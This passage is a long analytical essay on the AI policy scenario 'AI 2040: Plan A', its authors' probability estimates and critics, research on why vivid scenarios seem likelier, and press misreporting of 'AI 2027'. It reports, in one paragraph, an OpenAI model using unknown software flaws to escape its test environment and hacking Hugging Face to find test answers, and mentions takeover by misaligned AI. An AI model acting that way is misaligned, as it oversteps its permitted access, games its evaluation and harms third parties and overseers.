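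Writing the story also did not settle one of its most important choices. In Plan A, the US does little to regulate its own companies until it has a deal with China. The authors had discussed regulating first and decided against it. Kokotajlo now thinks that was a mistake, and credits feedback from various people. He expects China to take an American offer more seriously if the US has already accepted burdensome rules at home, and those rules would bring some benefit even if the talks failed.

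The team concedes four drawbacks of the method. Readers of a story cannot see which parts the writers are sure of, or which details the argument depends on, so they may argue over trivia. A story takes longer to read than a list of principles. Writers can become more confident while remaining confused about the parts they skipped over. They can also become too attached to one future, even though their best guess may be unlikely. Supplements and footnotes help with the first problem but add to the reading time. In September 2026 the team added a one-page summary for policymakers.

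### Three different odds

The authors do not expect the US to follow their advice. One of them, Eli Lifland, compared Plan A with the main alternatives in a supplement called "Comparing Possible Plans". According to Hamamoto's account, five of the six authors estimated how likely each plan was to happen. Lifland also estimated how likely each was to lead to a great future if the US attempted it from early 2029.

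| Plan | What happens | Chance that it happens (five authors) | Chance of a great future if tried (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree to a verified slowdown | 3–15% | 42% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the time gained on safety | 8–15% | 25% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies through regulation | 8–25% | 25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 20% |
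| D | Companies race at almost full speed | 25–50% | 10% |

"AI 2040" also describes a Plan S, in which countries stop advancing AI indefinitely, but the supplement includes its probability under "other". All five authors consider Plan D the most likely. Larsen gives it 50%, and the other four give it between 25% and 30%.

The 80,000 Hours interview summary gives a higher estimate, 5 to 20%, most likely because it covers Plan A "or something like it". That might include, for example, a slowdown deal with transparency rules too weak to meet the supplement's definition. Timing may also have contributed, because Kokotajlo had raised his own estimate above 15% by early August.

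Friedman cites a third figure from the team's analysis, a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. The three figures concern different questions: whether governments will adopt the plan, whether the deal will last, and whether things will turn out well. They are easy to confuse. Hamamoto's first version gave 42% as the team's estimate of Plan A's chance of success, which he later corrected. Someone who puts the chance of adoption at 10% and accepts Lifland's 42% should put the chance of reaching a great future through Plan A at only about 4%.

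### Backing an unlikely plan

Lifland's figures can be used to estimate how much a campaign for an unlikely plan would help. If a campaign raises the chance of Plan A from 10% to 12%, and both percentage points come from Plan D, the chance of a great future rises by 0.02 × (0.42 − 0.10) = 0.0064, or about two-thirds of a percentage point. That is a large gain from one campaign if the alternative may be a catastrophe. An increase from 3% to 5% would give the same result, because the calculation uses the size of the increase and not the starting chance.

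This assumes that the campaign can raise the odds of a deal with China by two percentage points. The low starting odds are some reason to doubt that, since whatever makes a deal unlikely may also make it hard for campaigners to improve the odds.

The calculation also assumes that the campaign has no effect on the other plans. Suppose it persuades some members of Congress to wait for a deal with China before regulating American companies, and this shifts five percentage points of probability from Plan C+ to Plan D. The chance of a great future would fall by 0.05 × (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.0075, which is more than the gain from making the campaigners' favourite plan more likely. Kokotajlo's change of mind about domestic regulation matters because a campaign for rules at home would not carry the same risk.

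Finally, the result depends on how much better Plan A is than racing. Lifland says he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D, but "very much not confident" in the precise estimates. His colleagues disagree widely about the size of the difference. They put the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 70 to 81% under Plan A. Under Plan D, Kokotajlo puts it at 10% and Ryan Greenblatt at 55%. Moving from racing to Plan A would therefore improve the odds by at least 60 percentage points on Kokotajlo's estimates, and by no more than 26 on Greenblatt's.

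### What the authors want and what they expect

Richard Ngo, a researcher who critiqued and helped improve the scenario before its release, calls it an "optimistic forecast". He objects that readers can't easily tell which parts the authors want and which they included for realism. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at an AI company, similarly complains that scenarios in general "blur the descriptive, predictive, and normative statements into one big story", and that so much detail can make the story seem more coherent than it is.

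The team partly conceded this. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, published five days after the scenario, it said it wished it had done better and pointed to a supplement, "Plan A Assumptions", written partly to clarify the matter. But it called the problem inherent to the format, and argued that most AI policy papers are worse because they let their authors avoid making any real claims about the future. It also disputed Krier's view that a scenario can easily be made to favour a particular outcome, saying that while writing Plan A it often found that ideas it liked contradicted another part of the story.

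Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he felt "a bit bad" about the confusion, and that the team might have done more to prevent it if it had delayed the launch. He suggested that readers treat the main recommendations in the supplement as recommendations, and everything else by default as a prediction of what would happen if governments followed them.

The rule works for large parts of the story, such as China's response to the American offer, but less well for the dividend. In the story, Americans receive $45,000 each in 2032 and people elsewhere receive an average of $1,200. Kokotajlo recommends both a dividend and some foreign aid, but the ratio is his team's guess at what American politics would allow. He would give foreigners more and, in the long run, would like the amounts to be equal. An Indian official who read only the story might reject Plan A because of a ratio that Kokotajlo does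 not support either.

The year in the title, which most readers will remember, is neither a recommendation nor much of a prediction on Alexander's account. In the scenario, superintelligence follows soon after people hand some powers of government to AI in 2040, but he writes that this is "just for narrative flow". He thinks that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that long.

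Most readers can probably tell that the scenario is a recommendation. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, describes it as normative and separates reasons to think the plan would fail from reasons to dislike what it would do if it worked. The confusion is mostly about which details are part of the recommendation. A label on the cover cannot clear that up, and a supplement helps only those who read it. This is a serious weakness in a document meant to win support, because people deciding whether to join a coalition need to know which terms they are being asked to accept.

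### Who supports the plan

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, collects dozens of responses to the plan. Some of the warmest came from Romeo Dean, Lifland and Greenblatt, who wrote the scenario. Many other respondents praised it as the best or most thorough plan available. Mowshowitz recommends reading the plan and taking it seriously, but says he does not endorse it.

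Several readers liked Plan A for different reasons. Boaz Barak of OpenAI did not agree with everything but welcomed the push to share information and spread the technology. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that warns about superintelligence, doubted that the plan would work as written but thought that trying it might produce evidence that would persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S. Tyler John wanted more nimble plans but was working on verification technology anyway. Despite these differences, all three might support better verification.

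They would still need to know the plan's minimum terms. Greenblatt describes its core as verification and very strong transparency. But in a comment below the reply to Krier, Larsen wrote that total research transparency was not essential and that looser rules would be consistent with Plan A. Kokotajlo had argued for total transparency, although some co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He thinks total transparency is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen. An AI company that might accept inspectors but would never publish its research therefore cannot easily tell whether the authors would count it as a supporter.

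The team also handled one potential ally poorly. Krier had criticised the plan harshly and called the AI safety community a monoculture, but he works at the kind of company whose cooperation the plan needs. In its reply, the team accused him of seriously mischaracterising the proposal and of "sneering". One reader said that parts of the reply made them think more favourably of Krier, and another said that some of the alleged misrepresentations were simply disagreements. According to Hamamoto, the team later softened the tone and withdrew two claims.

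Framing the problem as a race with China has won over some readers and put off others. Kokotajlo says his team wrote about the race because policymakers in Washington already think in those terms. Mowshowitz agrees that those policymakers would have dismissed a scenario without one. Ngo fears that the scenario reinforces a harmful story, and would rather tell people that nobody wins a race in which the winner loses control of its AI. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that "maybe he's right about that". If so, a plan for ending the race may have helped convince some readers that a race is unavoidable.

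People who do not expect superintelligence have little reason to join. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that the scenario seemed so implausible that he did not know where to start. He described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people, like him, who do not.

On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee whose remit includes disaster management. He asked for much greater transparency from the AI industry and for leading companies to cut the share of their computing power they spend on AI research from around half to something like 10%, leaving more for customers and safety work. Congress could require either without China's agreement, so these requests were closer to the domestic regulation his team had begun to propose in August than to the deal in the story.

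The hearing shows that Kokotajlo can get legislators' attention, but it is weak evidence that Plan A was the reason. *AI 2027*, which Vice President Vance had read, had already made him famous. Hamamoto's list of the main events from the launch until October includes no government or company adopting the plan.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 19 days after the launch, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to Hamamoto, they asked the US government to support an international effort to deliberately pace automated AI development. Kokotajlo found the letter very encouraging. He summed up its message as "How about not plan D?" and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

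The request resembles Plan A, and AI company employees were among the people most likely to have read the scenario. But they had other reasons to worry that month. An OpenAI model had used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and then hacked Hugging Face, a separate company, in search of the test's answers. Kokotajlo discussed the incident in the interview he recorded on 27 and 28 July, so it was already public when the letter came out. The signatories could also see AI taking over more of the research at their own companies. And collecting so many signatures from rival firms takes time, so the organisers may have started before they could read Plan A.

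Plan A's influence would be easier to trace if the signatories had borrowed one of its unusual ideas, such as total research transparency. In its reply to Krier, the team asks where else anyone has seriously proposed this, so a letter demanding that companies publish almost all their research would probably owe something to Plan A. The description Hamamoto takes from the team's blog mentions no such demand, only international pacing, which people had advocated long before July 2026.

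Later events also suggest that the incident mattered. Hamamoto attributes the September essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown to the prospect of AI improving itself and the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei's reasons may have differed from the employees', but he was responding to the same events at about the same time.

The plan and the incident may also have worked together. Alexander says the team released Plan A in the spirit of the economist Milton Friedman, who held that real political change happens only in a crisis and follows whichever plausible plan is ready. An incident can convince people that something must be done even if they don't know what to do. An employee alarmed by the attack who had read Plan A would have known of at least one detailed proposal for an international slowdown. Alexander also suggests using the plan as a "floor" by asking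 whether a politician's AI policy would lead to an outcome at least as good, which readers can do even if they think Plan A will never happen.

On 3 August, Kevin Frazier, the host of the Lawfare podcast, said that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate of the likelihood of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered that of Plan D from 30% to 20% after the Hugging Face incident. Kokotajlo did not dispute the figures, but he did not explain them because Frazier went on to ask about the feedback he had received. If the figures are right, Kokotajlo had become more hopeful that the US would not simply race, but Plan A gained only three of the ten percentage points that Plan D lost, and the rest went to other plans.

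## Why vivid scenarios seem more likely than they are

*AI 2040: Plan A* follows Washington and Beijing through more than a decade of decisions, most of which make sense given the ones before. A reader may finish it thinking that events could well go this way, even though five of its authors put the chance of a deal like the one it describes at 15% or less. In experiments since the 1970s, psychologists have found that describing, imagining or explaining an event often makes it seem more likely, although the effect can disappear or even reverse.

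### Ten likely steps

As with the four conditions for a 2029 agreement, the chances of a scenario's steps multiply. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has only about an 11% chance, even though each step is likely. For the whole scenario to have a 50% chance, each step would need a chance of about 93%.

The 11% applies to the story exactly as written. The ending can be more likely, because other events could also lead to it. If the ending had a 30% chance even when events departed from the story, its total chance would be 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.3, or about 38%. A critic can therefore show that the events of *AI 2027* are unlikely to happen in that order without showing that superintelligence is unlikely. A reader who expects superintelligence still has no reason to expect it to arrive by that route.

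A plan usually succeeds in one way but can fail in many. Suppose twenty independent events each have a 5% chance of wrecking a US-China agreement. The chance that at least one of them does is about 64%, yet a story about any one of them would seem far-fetched. Tversky and Kahneman warned in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that, for this reason, people who estimate odds by constructing scenarios tend to favour the success of a plan over an equally probable failure.

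### Adding a cause

Two things cannot both happen more often than either one happens. This is the conjunction rule, and breaking it is called the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been concerned about discrimination as a student. Most people ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as more likely than "bank teller". When the description said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the two correctly.

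They also tested predictions. In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about events in 1983. In July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, where most were professional analysts and many used scenarios. In both studies, one group estimated the chance of an outcome, and another estimated the chance of the same outcome together with a possible cause. The table gives the geometric mean of each group's estimates.

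| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

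Professional forecasters rated the story about Poland more than three times as likely as the diplomatic break that was only one part of it. Some critics of the Linda problem suspect that people take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller but not a feminist". The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this misreading cannot explain the Istanbul result, because each forecaster saw only one version and had nothing to contrast it with.

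The same design makes it impossible to tell which group was wrong. The forecasters who saw the shorter version may not have thought of Poland. If so, the longer version reminded the others of a real danger, and their 0.47% may have been the better estimate. The difference was also only a third of a percentage point, on a scale with nine options, so it doesn't show that a good story would raise a 10% estimate to 30%.

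The researchers had better evidence that causal links make the extra detail persuasive. They told 115 students about a Mr F., chosen at random from a health survey, and asked which was more probable: that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. About 58% wrongly chose the second. In another version, the person over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., whose age could not help explain Mr F.'s heart attack, and the error rate fell to 29%.

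Adding a motive can also make an act seem more likely. Another 171 students ranked the likelihood of possible police conclusions about a secretive businessman under investigation. When one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23% thought it more likely than his being a drug addict. When that conclusion included the motive of stopping the employee from talking to the police, 50% did, although he could have had many other reasons to kill someone. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive has this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely on its own, and would not have occurred to the reader immediately.

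Plan A gives a motive that may fit this description. China accepts the American offer because the deal guarantees it a tie in a race it is losing. A reader who had never thought of that motive may now find Chinese agreement much more believable. That could be entirely justified, since the incentive may be real. But the reader should then raise their estimate of the chance that China agrees at all, and put the chance that it agrees for this particular reason somewhat lower.

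People make these errors even when they have money at stake and a reason to be careful. In another test, students chose among sequences of colours and could win $25 if theirs came up when the researchers rolled a die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose a sequence that was identical to another option except for one extra roll at the front, so it could never win unless the shorter one did too. The share was about the same among students who only imagined playing.

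The wording of the question made more difference. When the researchers asked for percentages in the health survey, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men over 55 with heart attacks than for all men with heart attacks. When they asked "how many of the 100 participants" instead, 25% made this mistake. The rate fell to 11% when they also first asked how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman say they designed their problems to bring out errors, so these rates don't measure how often people make the mistake in ordinary life.

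### Imagining and explaining

In an experiment with 97 undergraduates in the autumn of 1976, some imagined Jimmy Carter winning the American presidential election and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reported that those who had imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than did those who had imagined a Ford victory. The experiment needed no new information about either candidate, so the difference is hard to justify as learning.

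Carroll's second experiment, with 93 undergraduates, had more mixed results. Students who imagined a good season for a champion college football team were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game than students who imagined a bad season. But the two groups did not differ in the win-loss record they predicted. Imagining success apparently affected predictions of a memorable event more than predictions of the team's record, though a single experiment cannot establish that as a rule.

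In both experiments, Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, but the explaining made no further difference. Carroll concluded that people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind easily. Tversky and Kahneman had named this the "availability heuristic" a few years earlier.

In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) gave another account, which has since become influential. He reviewed experiments in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after explaining or imagining it. He argued that people temporarily assume the possibility is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. They then frame the problem around it, read ambiguous evidence in its favour, look for more supporting evidence and pay less attention to alternatives that might fit equally well. On this view, any task that requires people to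 treat a hypothesis as true, such as reading a scenario, is enough to raise their confidence in it.

Two studies described in *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) suggest that the effect is fairly robust. In a 1977 study, people read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and then explained why a patient might later have done something, such as contribute to the Peace Corps. They came to think the event more likely even though they knew the researchers had made it up. In the other study, people who had explained a theory about social behaviour remained more confident in it a week later.

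In three experiments, Hirt and Markman reduced the effect by having some participants explain two possible outcomes instead of one. Explaining a second outcome made people's judgements less biased even when it was not the opposite of the first, because it prompted them to think of still more possibilities. The second outcome had to be plausible, so a scenario team that pairs its preferred future with a ridiculous alternative will probably benefit little.

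Imagining can also make an event seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, found that imagining an illness made it seem more likely when it was easy to picture and less likely when it was hard. Someone who struggles to imagine an event may take the difficulty as a sign that it will not happen. This may help to explain some reactions to Plan A. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he did not know where to start, and reading on probably did not make him more confident in it. Lee also has arguments against the scenario, so his doubts may not come only from difficulty imagining it.

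### When every outcome seems likelier

An obvious remedy is to write several scenarios instead of one. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for measuring the accuracy of experts' predictions, tested this by having political experts work through many possible futures for the Japanese economy and the break-up of Canada. He described the results in a 2005 book, and the economist Bryan Caplan summarised them on the economics site Econlib in 2006.

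Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one outcome will happen. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts had started with the general idea that Canada might break up, then divided it into specific stories: Quebec leaves, the Maritime provinces try to stay with Ontario, and Alberta considers joining the United States. Each story was plausible and vivid, and while considering one, the experts overlooked the others.

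An expert in this position could bring the total back to 100% by dividing every figure by 1.58, which would lower a 30% estimate to 19%. The numbers would then be consistent but not necessarily accurate. Caplan reports that the exercise raised the experts' probabilities for events that did not happen, so the experts became less accurate as well as less consistent.

The effect was strongest among specialists who were also "foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded thinkers who draw on many ideas. "Hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, tended to dismiss the odder stories. Foxes had predicted better than hedgehogs in most of Tetlock's other research. Specialists probably find it easier to supply the details that make an unlikely story convincing, and open-minded specialists are less inclined to reject the story. Organisers of AI workshops often look for open-minded specialists.

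Considering alternatives made judgements worse in Tetlock's study but better in Hirt and Markman's. The form of the questions may partly explain the difference. If people have to mark a single point between success and failure, a stronger case for failure must move the mark away from success. But if they give a separate probability for each of six outcomes, they can raise all six.

There is also evidence in favor of scenario planning. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker, a researcher on business decisions, reported that people who worked with several scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. A manager who had expected an oil price of $70 to $80 might afterwards say $50 to $110. This is usually an improvement, because most people's ranges are too narrow. It is also compatible with what Tetlock found, because in both cases people had begun to take more possibilities seriously. That helps people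 who were too sure of one outcome, but it can make probabilities worse if they were already reasonable.

In a 2015 study by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues, scenarios changed experts' judgements of long-range investments, but not in any single direction. This makes sense if the experts responded to the scenarios' content. Expanding a port looks like a good investment in a scenario where the port is busy in 2040, and a waste in one where trade collapses. Because the experts were judging decisions in their own field, the study is closer to ordinary scenario planning than an experiment with students and a football team. It is weaker evidence about whether scenarios make the futures they describe seem more likely, since an expert can think better of an investment without thinking any particular future more likely.

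Scenario methods can also accompany better forecasting. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped lead, some forecasters learned to develop scenarios and others learned to reason with probabilities. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that the training took less than an hour a year and was one of the rare kinds that help people overcome their biases. The scenario lessons taught that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%, a rule that Tetlock's experts on Canada had broken.

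### The British AI scenarios

The British government's first AI scenarios offer some evidence of how ordinary people react to stories about AI. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how the Government Office for Science had a research company discuss the five scenarios with 32 people in three places. Participants attended one workshop in person and another online. They discussed the risks and opportunities in each scenario and how plausible it seemed.

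| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | How plausible participants found it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Powerful open models cause accidents and help criminals | Largely plausible; some thought it was already starting |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Companies automate many jobs and the public objects | Inevitable, including the objections |
| AI "Wild West" | Many different systems spread, and so does misuse | Somewhat plausible if the government regulates badly |
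| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | One system may be too capable for anyone to test fully | Mixed views; some found it quite plausible |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slower than investors hoped | Divided; some remembered earlier technologies that had not lived up to the hype |

GO-Science deliberately made the scenarios gloomy. It left out any largely favourable future, and it left out anything the British government might do so that officials could test policies against the scenarios. Facilitators told participants this at the start and reminded them throughout the session. Participants still called one scenario inevitable, though it assumed the government would do nothing new for seven years. They may have meant only that job losses were coming, which many people believe without having read a scenario.

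Participants also found the risks of AI easier to imagine and the opportunities harder to grasp or value. If people judge likelihood by how easily they can picture something, they will tend to overestimate the risks relative to the benefits. GO-Science acknowledges that its choice of scenarios probably contributed to this imbalance. But participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw the scenarios, so the scenarios cannot be the whole explanation.

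The workshops were not an experiment, because the researchers did not ask for probabilities before and after and had no comparison group that discussed the same risks without the stories. Participants could also find all four scenarios plausible without contradicting themselves, since "plausible" does not mean "probable". Tetlock's experts did contradict themselves when they gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to 158%. GO-Science's scenarios are not strictly exclusive, since GO-Science expects the real future to contain parts of several.

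The Government Office for Science says in its 2026 update that estimating the likelihood of each scenario is outside the report's scope. This avoids false precision, but officials who use the scenarios to decide how much to spend on a danger still need some idea of how likely it is. Without an estimate in the report, they will have to rely on their own impressions, which may depend on which scenario was easiest to picture.

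### Wanting a future and expecting it

The British participants liked the AI Disappoints scenario best because it did not frighten them, and some called it ideal, but they were divided about whether it would happen. They judged how much they would like a future separately from how likely it was. A vision is supposed to influence how much people would like a future, but most of the experiments above measured only how likely people thought it was.

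Imagination can make unwelcome events seem likelier too. Sherman and colleagues describe a 1982 study in which people imagined either winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. In both cases, they became more inclined to believe that the event could happen to them. In the same study, homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe when they had the chance. This result is more useful to anyone building a coalition because subscribing is an action. But it doesn't show whether the homeowners wanted cable television more or simply saw themselves as likely customers.

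If a legislator starts supporting audits of AI companies after reading *AI 2027*, the story may have persuaded them that a disaster is more likely, or that audits would help more if one threatened. Evidence that AI is progressing slowly should weaken their support in the first case but might make little difference in the second. Researchers could not distinguish the two cases with a survey that measured only support for audits.

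### From one sentence to ninety pages

Most of these experiments used a few lines of text or a short exercise, so they are only indirect evidence of how people respond to a story as long as Plan A. A long scenario could have a stronger effect because it has more steps. If readers slightly overestimate the probability of each of ten steps, at 90% instead of 80%, multiplying those probabilities gives 35% for the whole story instead of 11%. Readers who don't multiply the probabilities may give an even higher estimate.

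Tversky and Kahneman suggest this happens because people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to occur. By the middle of a long scenario, a reader is asking whether China would sign given everything that has happened so far in the story. "Probably" may be the right answer, but the reader is mistaken to let it influence their estimate of the whole story, most of which has yet to happen.

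Unlike the sentence about Poland, long scenarios usually contain evidence. Someone who learns from Plan A's supplements how inspectors could verify a pause has good reason to think a deal is somewhat more likely. A researcher who found that Plan A had raised readers' estimates would therefore have to show that the story, rather than the arguments, caused the increase.

People who read about AI policy also tend to have firmer opinions than students asked about a stranger's heart attack. The 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk barely changed their minds after long discussions with people who disagreed. Vivid stories may have more effect on readers who have not formed an opinion, including many legislators.

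The timescales also differ. An effect that lasts a week could influence a vote on Thursday, but a coalition for a slowdown in 2029 would have to last for years, and its members would see how AI developed in that time.

A more direct test would randomly divide people into three groups. One would read a scenario, another would read the same claims and evidence as a list, and the third would read something unrelated. Everyone would estimate the chance of the main events and say how much they wanted those events, then answer again some months later. If the scenario raised estimates more than the list did, the difference would be due to the storytelling. The audience's average estimate rose by about six percentage points after the Harvard event on AI risk, but that event had no such comparison groups.

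### Writers and readers

Reading a scenario seems to be enough to make it seem more likely. The forecasters in Istanbul only had to read a sentence, and Tešić and Hahn write that research has consistently found people more confident in an event after someone has given them an explanation for it. The AI Futures Project has conceded that writing a scenario in detail can lead its writers to overestimate its likelihood. Writers might seem more exposed to the effect than readers, since they spend longer imagining the scenario and have to explain why each step follows, but Carroll found that explaining an event added nothing to imagining it.

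Participants may still be more prone in practice to overestimate a scenario's likelihood. They have more time to become attached to the story, and organisers often choose open-minded specialists, the group that did worst in Tetlock's exercise. Anyone who has defended a scenario in front of colleagues also has a reason to keep believing it.

But participants see other ways the story could have gone, which readers usually do not. Members of the CEPS workshop watched colleagues put red dots on their reasoning, and had to rewrite one scenario. The Plan A team had run about 100 tabletop exercises, many of which ended badly, whereas readers get a single story that ends well. Hirt and Markman's findings suggest that seeing these plausible alternatives should have given the team some protection against overestimating the likelihood of their own story. Their estimates of 3–15% do not look inflated,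 although only estimates from before they started writing could show whether the figures had risen.

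## Scenarios that were reported as forecasts

The experiments on vivid stories tested people who had read, imagined or explained an event, but many people know *AI 2027* only from its title or a headline, which are too short to explain its uncertainty. *AI 2027* was a forecast, but climate researchers, energy analysts and pandemic planners have had similar trouble with three scenarios that were not: a high-emissions pathway called RCP8.5, the International Energy Agency's *Net Zero by 2050*, and a pandemic exercise called Event 201.

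### The most likely year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) states in its foreword that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that the authors' goal was "predictive accuracy". People who call it a forecast are right, though they would be wrong to call Plan A one. Their usual mistake is to think the authors were confident about the date.

In the scenario, AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and have superintelligence by about the end of that year. The story then has two endings. In one, the US and China keep racing, and in 2030 an AI that doesn't share human goals kills nearly everyone. In the other, the leading company slows down slightly and people survive.

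The authors chose 2027 because it was roughly their mode, the single most likely year. The median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%, and it can be much later. Suppose a forecaster gives these chances for the arrival of some kind of AI:

| Year | Chance that it arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
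| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| Later or never | 43% | |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2030. The forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving it only a 20% chance. The mode is earlier than the median because the later possibilities are spread thinly over many years.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the AI 2027 project began, but by publication it had moved to 2028, and Eli Lifland's was 2031. The team kept 2027 partly because it was still the single year Kokotajlo thought most likely and partly, Scott Alexander admitted, because it would have been annoying to change. Alexander announced the scenario in *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning events had roughly a one in five chance of moving at least that quickly.

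The website carried a similar warning. According to a comment quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the first footnote on the front page explained that the scenario showed roughly the authors' mode and that their medians were somewhat later. This information was available from the start to readers who followed the footnote and knew what a mode was.

Even "most likely" only loosely describes a whole story. In episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Lifland explained that a writer who always picks the most likely event ends up with a story that is too normal. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, such a story would never include it, although the chance of it happening at least once in two years is about 52%. The team also had to invent details it thought improbable, such as the particular goals the AI develops, which Lifland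 recalled giving a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

Long research supplements, graphs and computer code gave the date an appearance of precision. A physicist who writes as titotal examined the timeline model and found that some of it did not justify that precision. One version of the model extrapolated the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The team gave about 40% of the weight to a curve on which each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity in under four years whether AI starts with tasks of 15 minutes or a millisecond. Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points and that the team had adjusted the model, although he thought the critique was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting.

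Another critic told Lifland that more disclaimers would not have helped, because the document's detail and academic style contradicted them. This is probably true of many readers. But the team thought its forecasts were among the best available, and Lifland worried that a stronger disclaimer would lead people to dismiss them as useless.

### Doomsday delayed

At the end of December 2025, the team released a new model of AI progress with later dates. In January, the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "doomsayer", and TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) called the forecast a deadline.

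The most exaggerated report came from the business magazine Inc. A blog's copy of its article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), opens with the claim that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, superintelligence does not yet exist in April 2027, and AI destroys humanity three years later in only one of the two endings.

Some of the articles were more careful than their headlines, but someone who read only the headline and opening would have missed the qualifications. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which closely matches the Guardian's report, begins by saying that an expert has "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Several paragraphs later, it says that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines, and it quotes Kokotajlo saying that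 the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* used the same quotation and also called 2027 the most likely year, but placed both below a reference to a "doom timeline".

The team replied with AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which accused the articles of three errors. Some had implied that the team was confident about 2027. Several had compared its old mode with a date from the new model that was closer to a median. And several had treated the model's default settings as Kokotajlo's when they were Lifland's, which were slower. Choosing the wrong comparison makes a large difference:

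| What is compared | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence in the scenario, then in the new model with Lifland's settings | End of 2027 | 2034 | 6 to 7 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | 3 to 4 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | 2 to 3 years |
| Most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |

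The journalists were right that the team's dates had moved later. The team conceded that its material had made their mistake easy, because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. It had labelled the default settings as Lifland's, but afterwards switched them to Kokotajlo's because he was the one people were writing about.

All of this happened even though the team had added a warning to the foreword on the *AI 2027* website on 22 November 2025, about six weeks before the headlines. In it, the team explained that 2027 had been its modal year and that its median estimates were later. By then the scenario had been famous for seven months, and people who already thought they knew what it predicted had little reason to read the foreword again.

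### The quarrel over the title

In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than 20 years, discussed the title *AI 2027* in the comments on his post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). He wrote that he had shaken his head at it because he thought it sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term gains. Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have chosen another title if he had objected before the launch.

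The team held a survey on the name. Kokotajlo ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. Looking back, he thought only the third would have been better than the chosen name. Colleagues had persuaded him that the title should be short and contain the year, and even the third option came with a proposed web address that included 2027.

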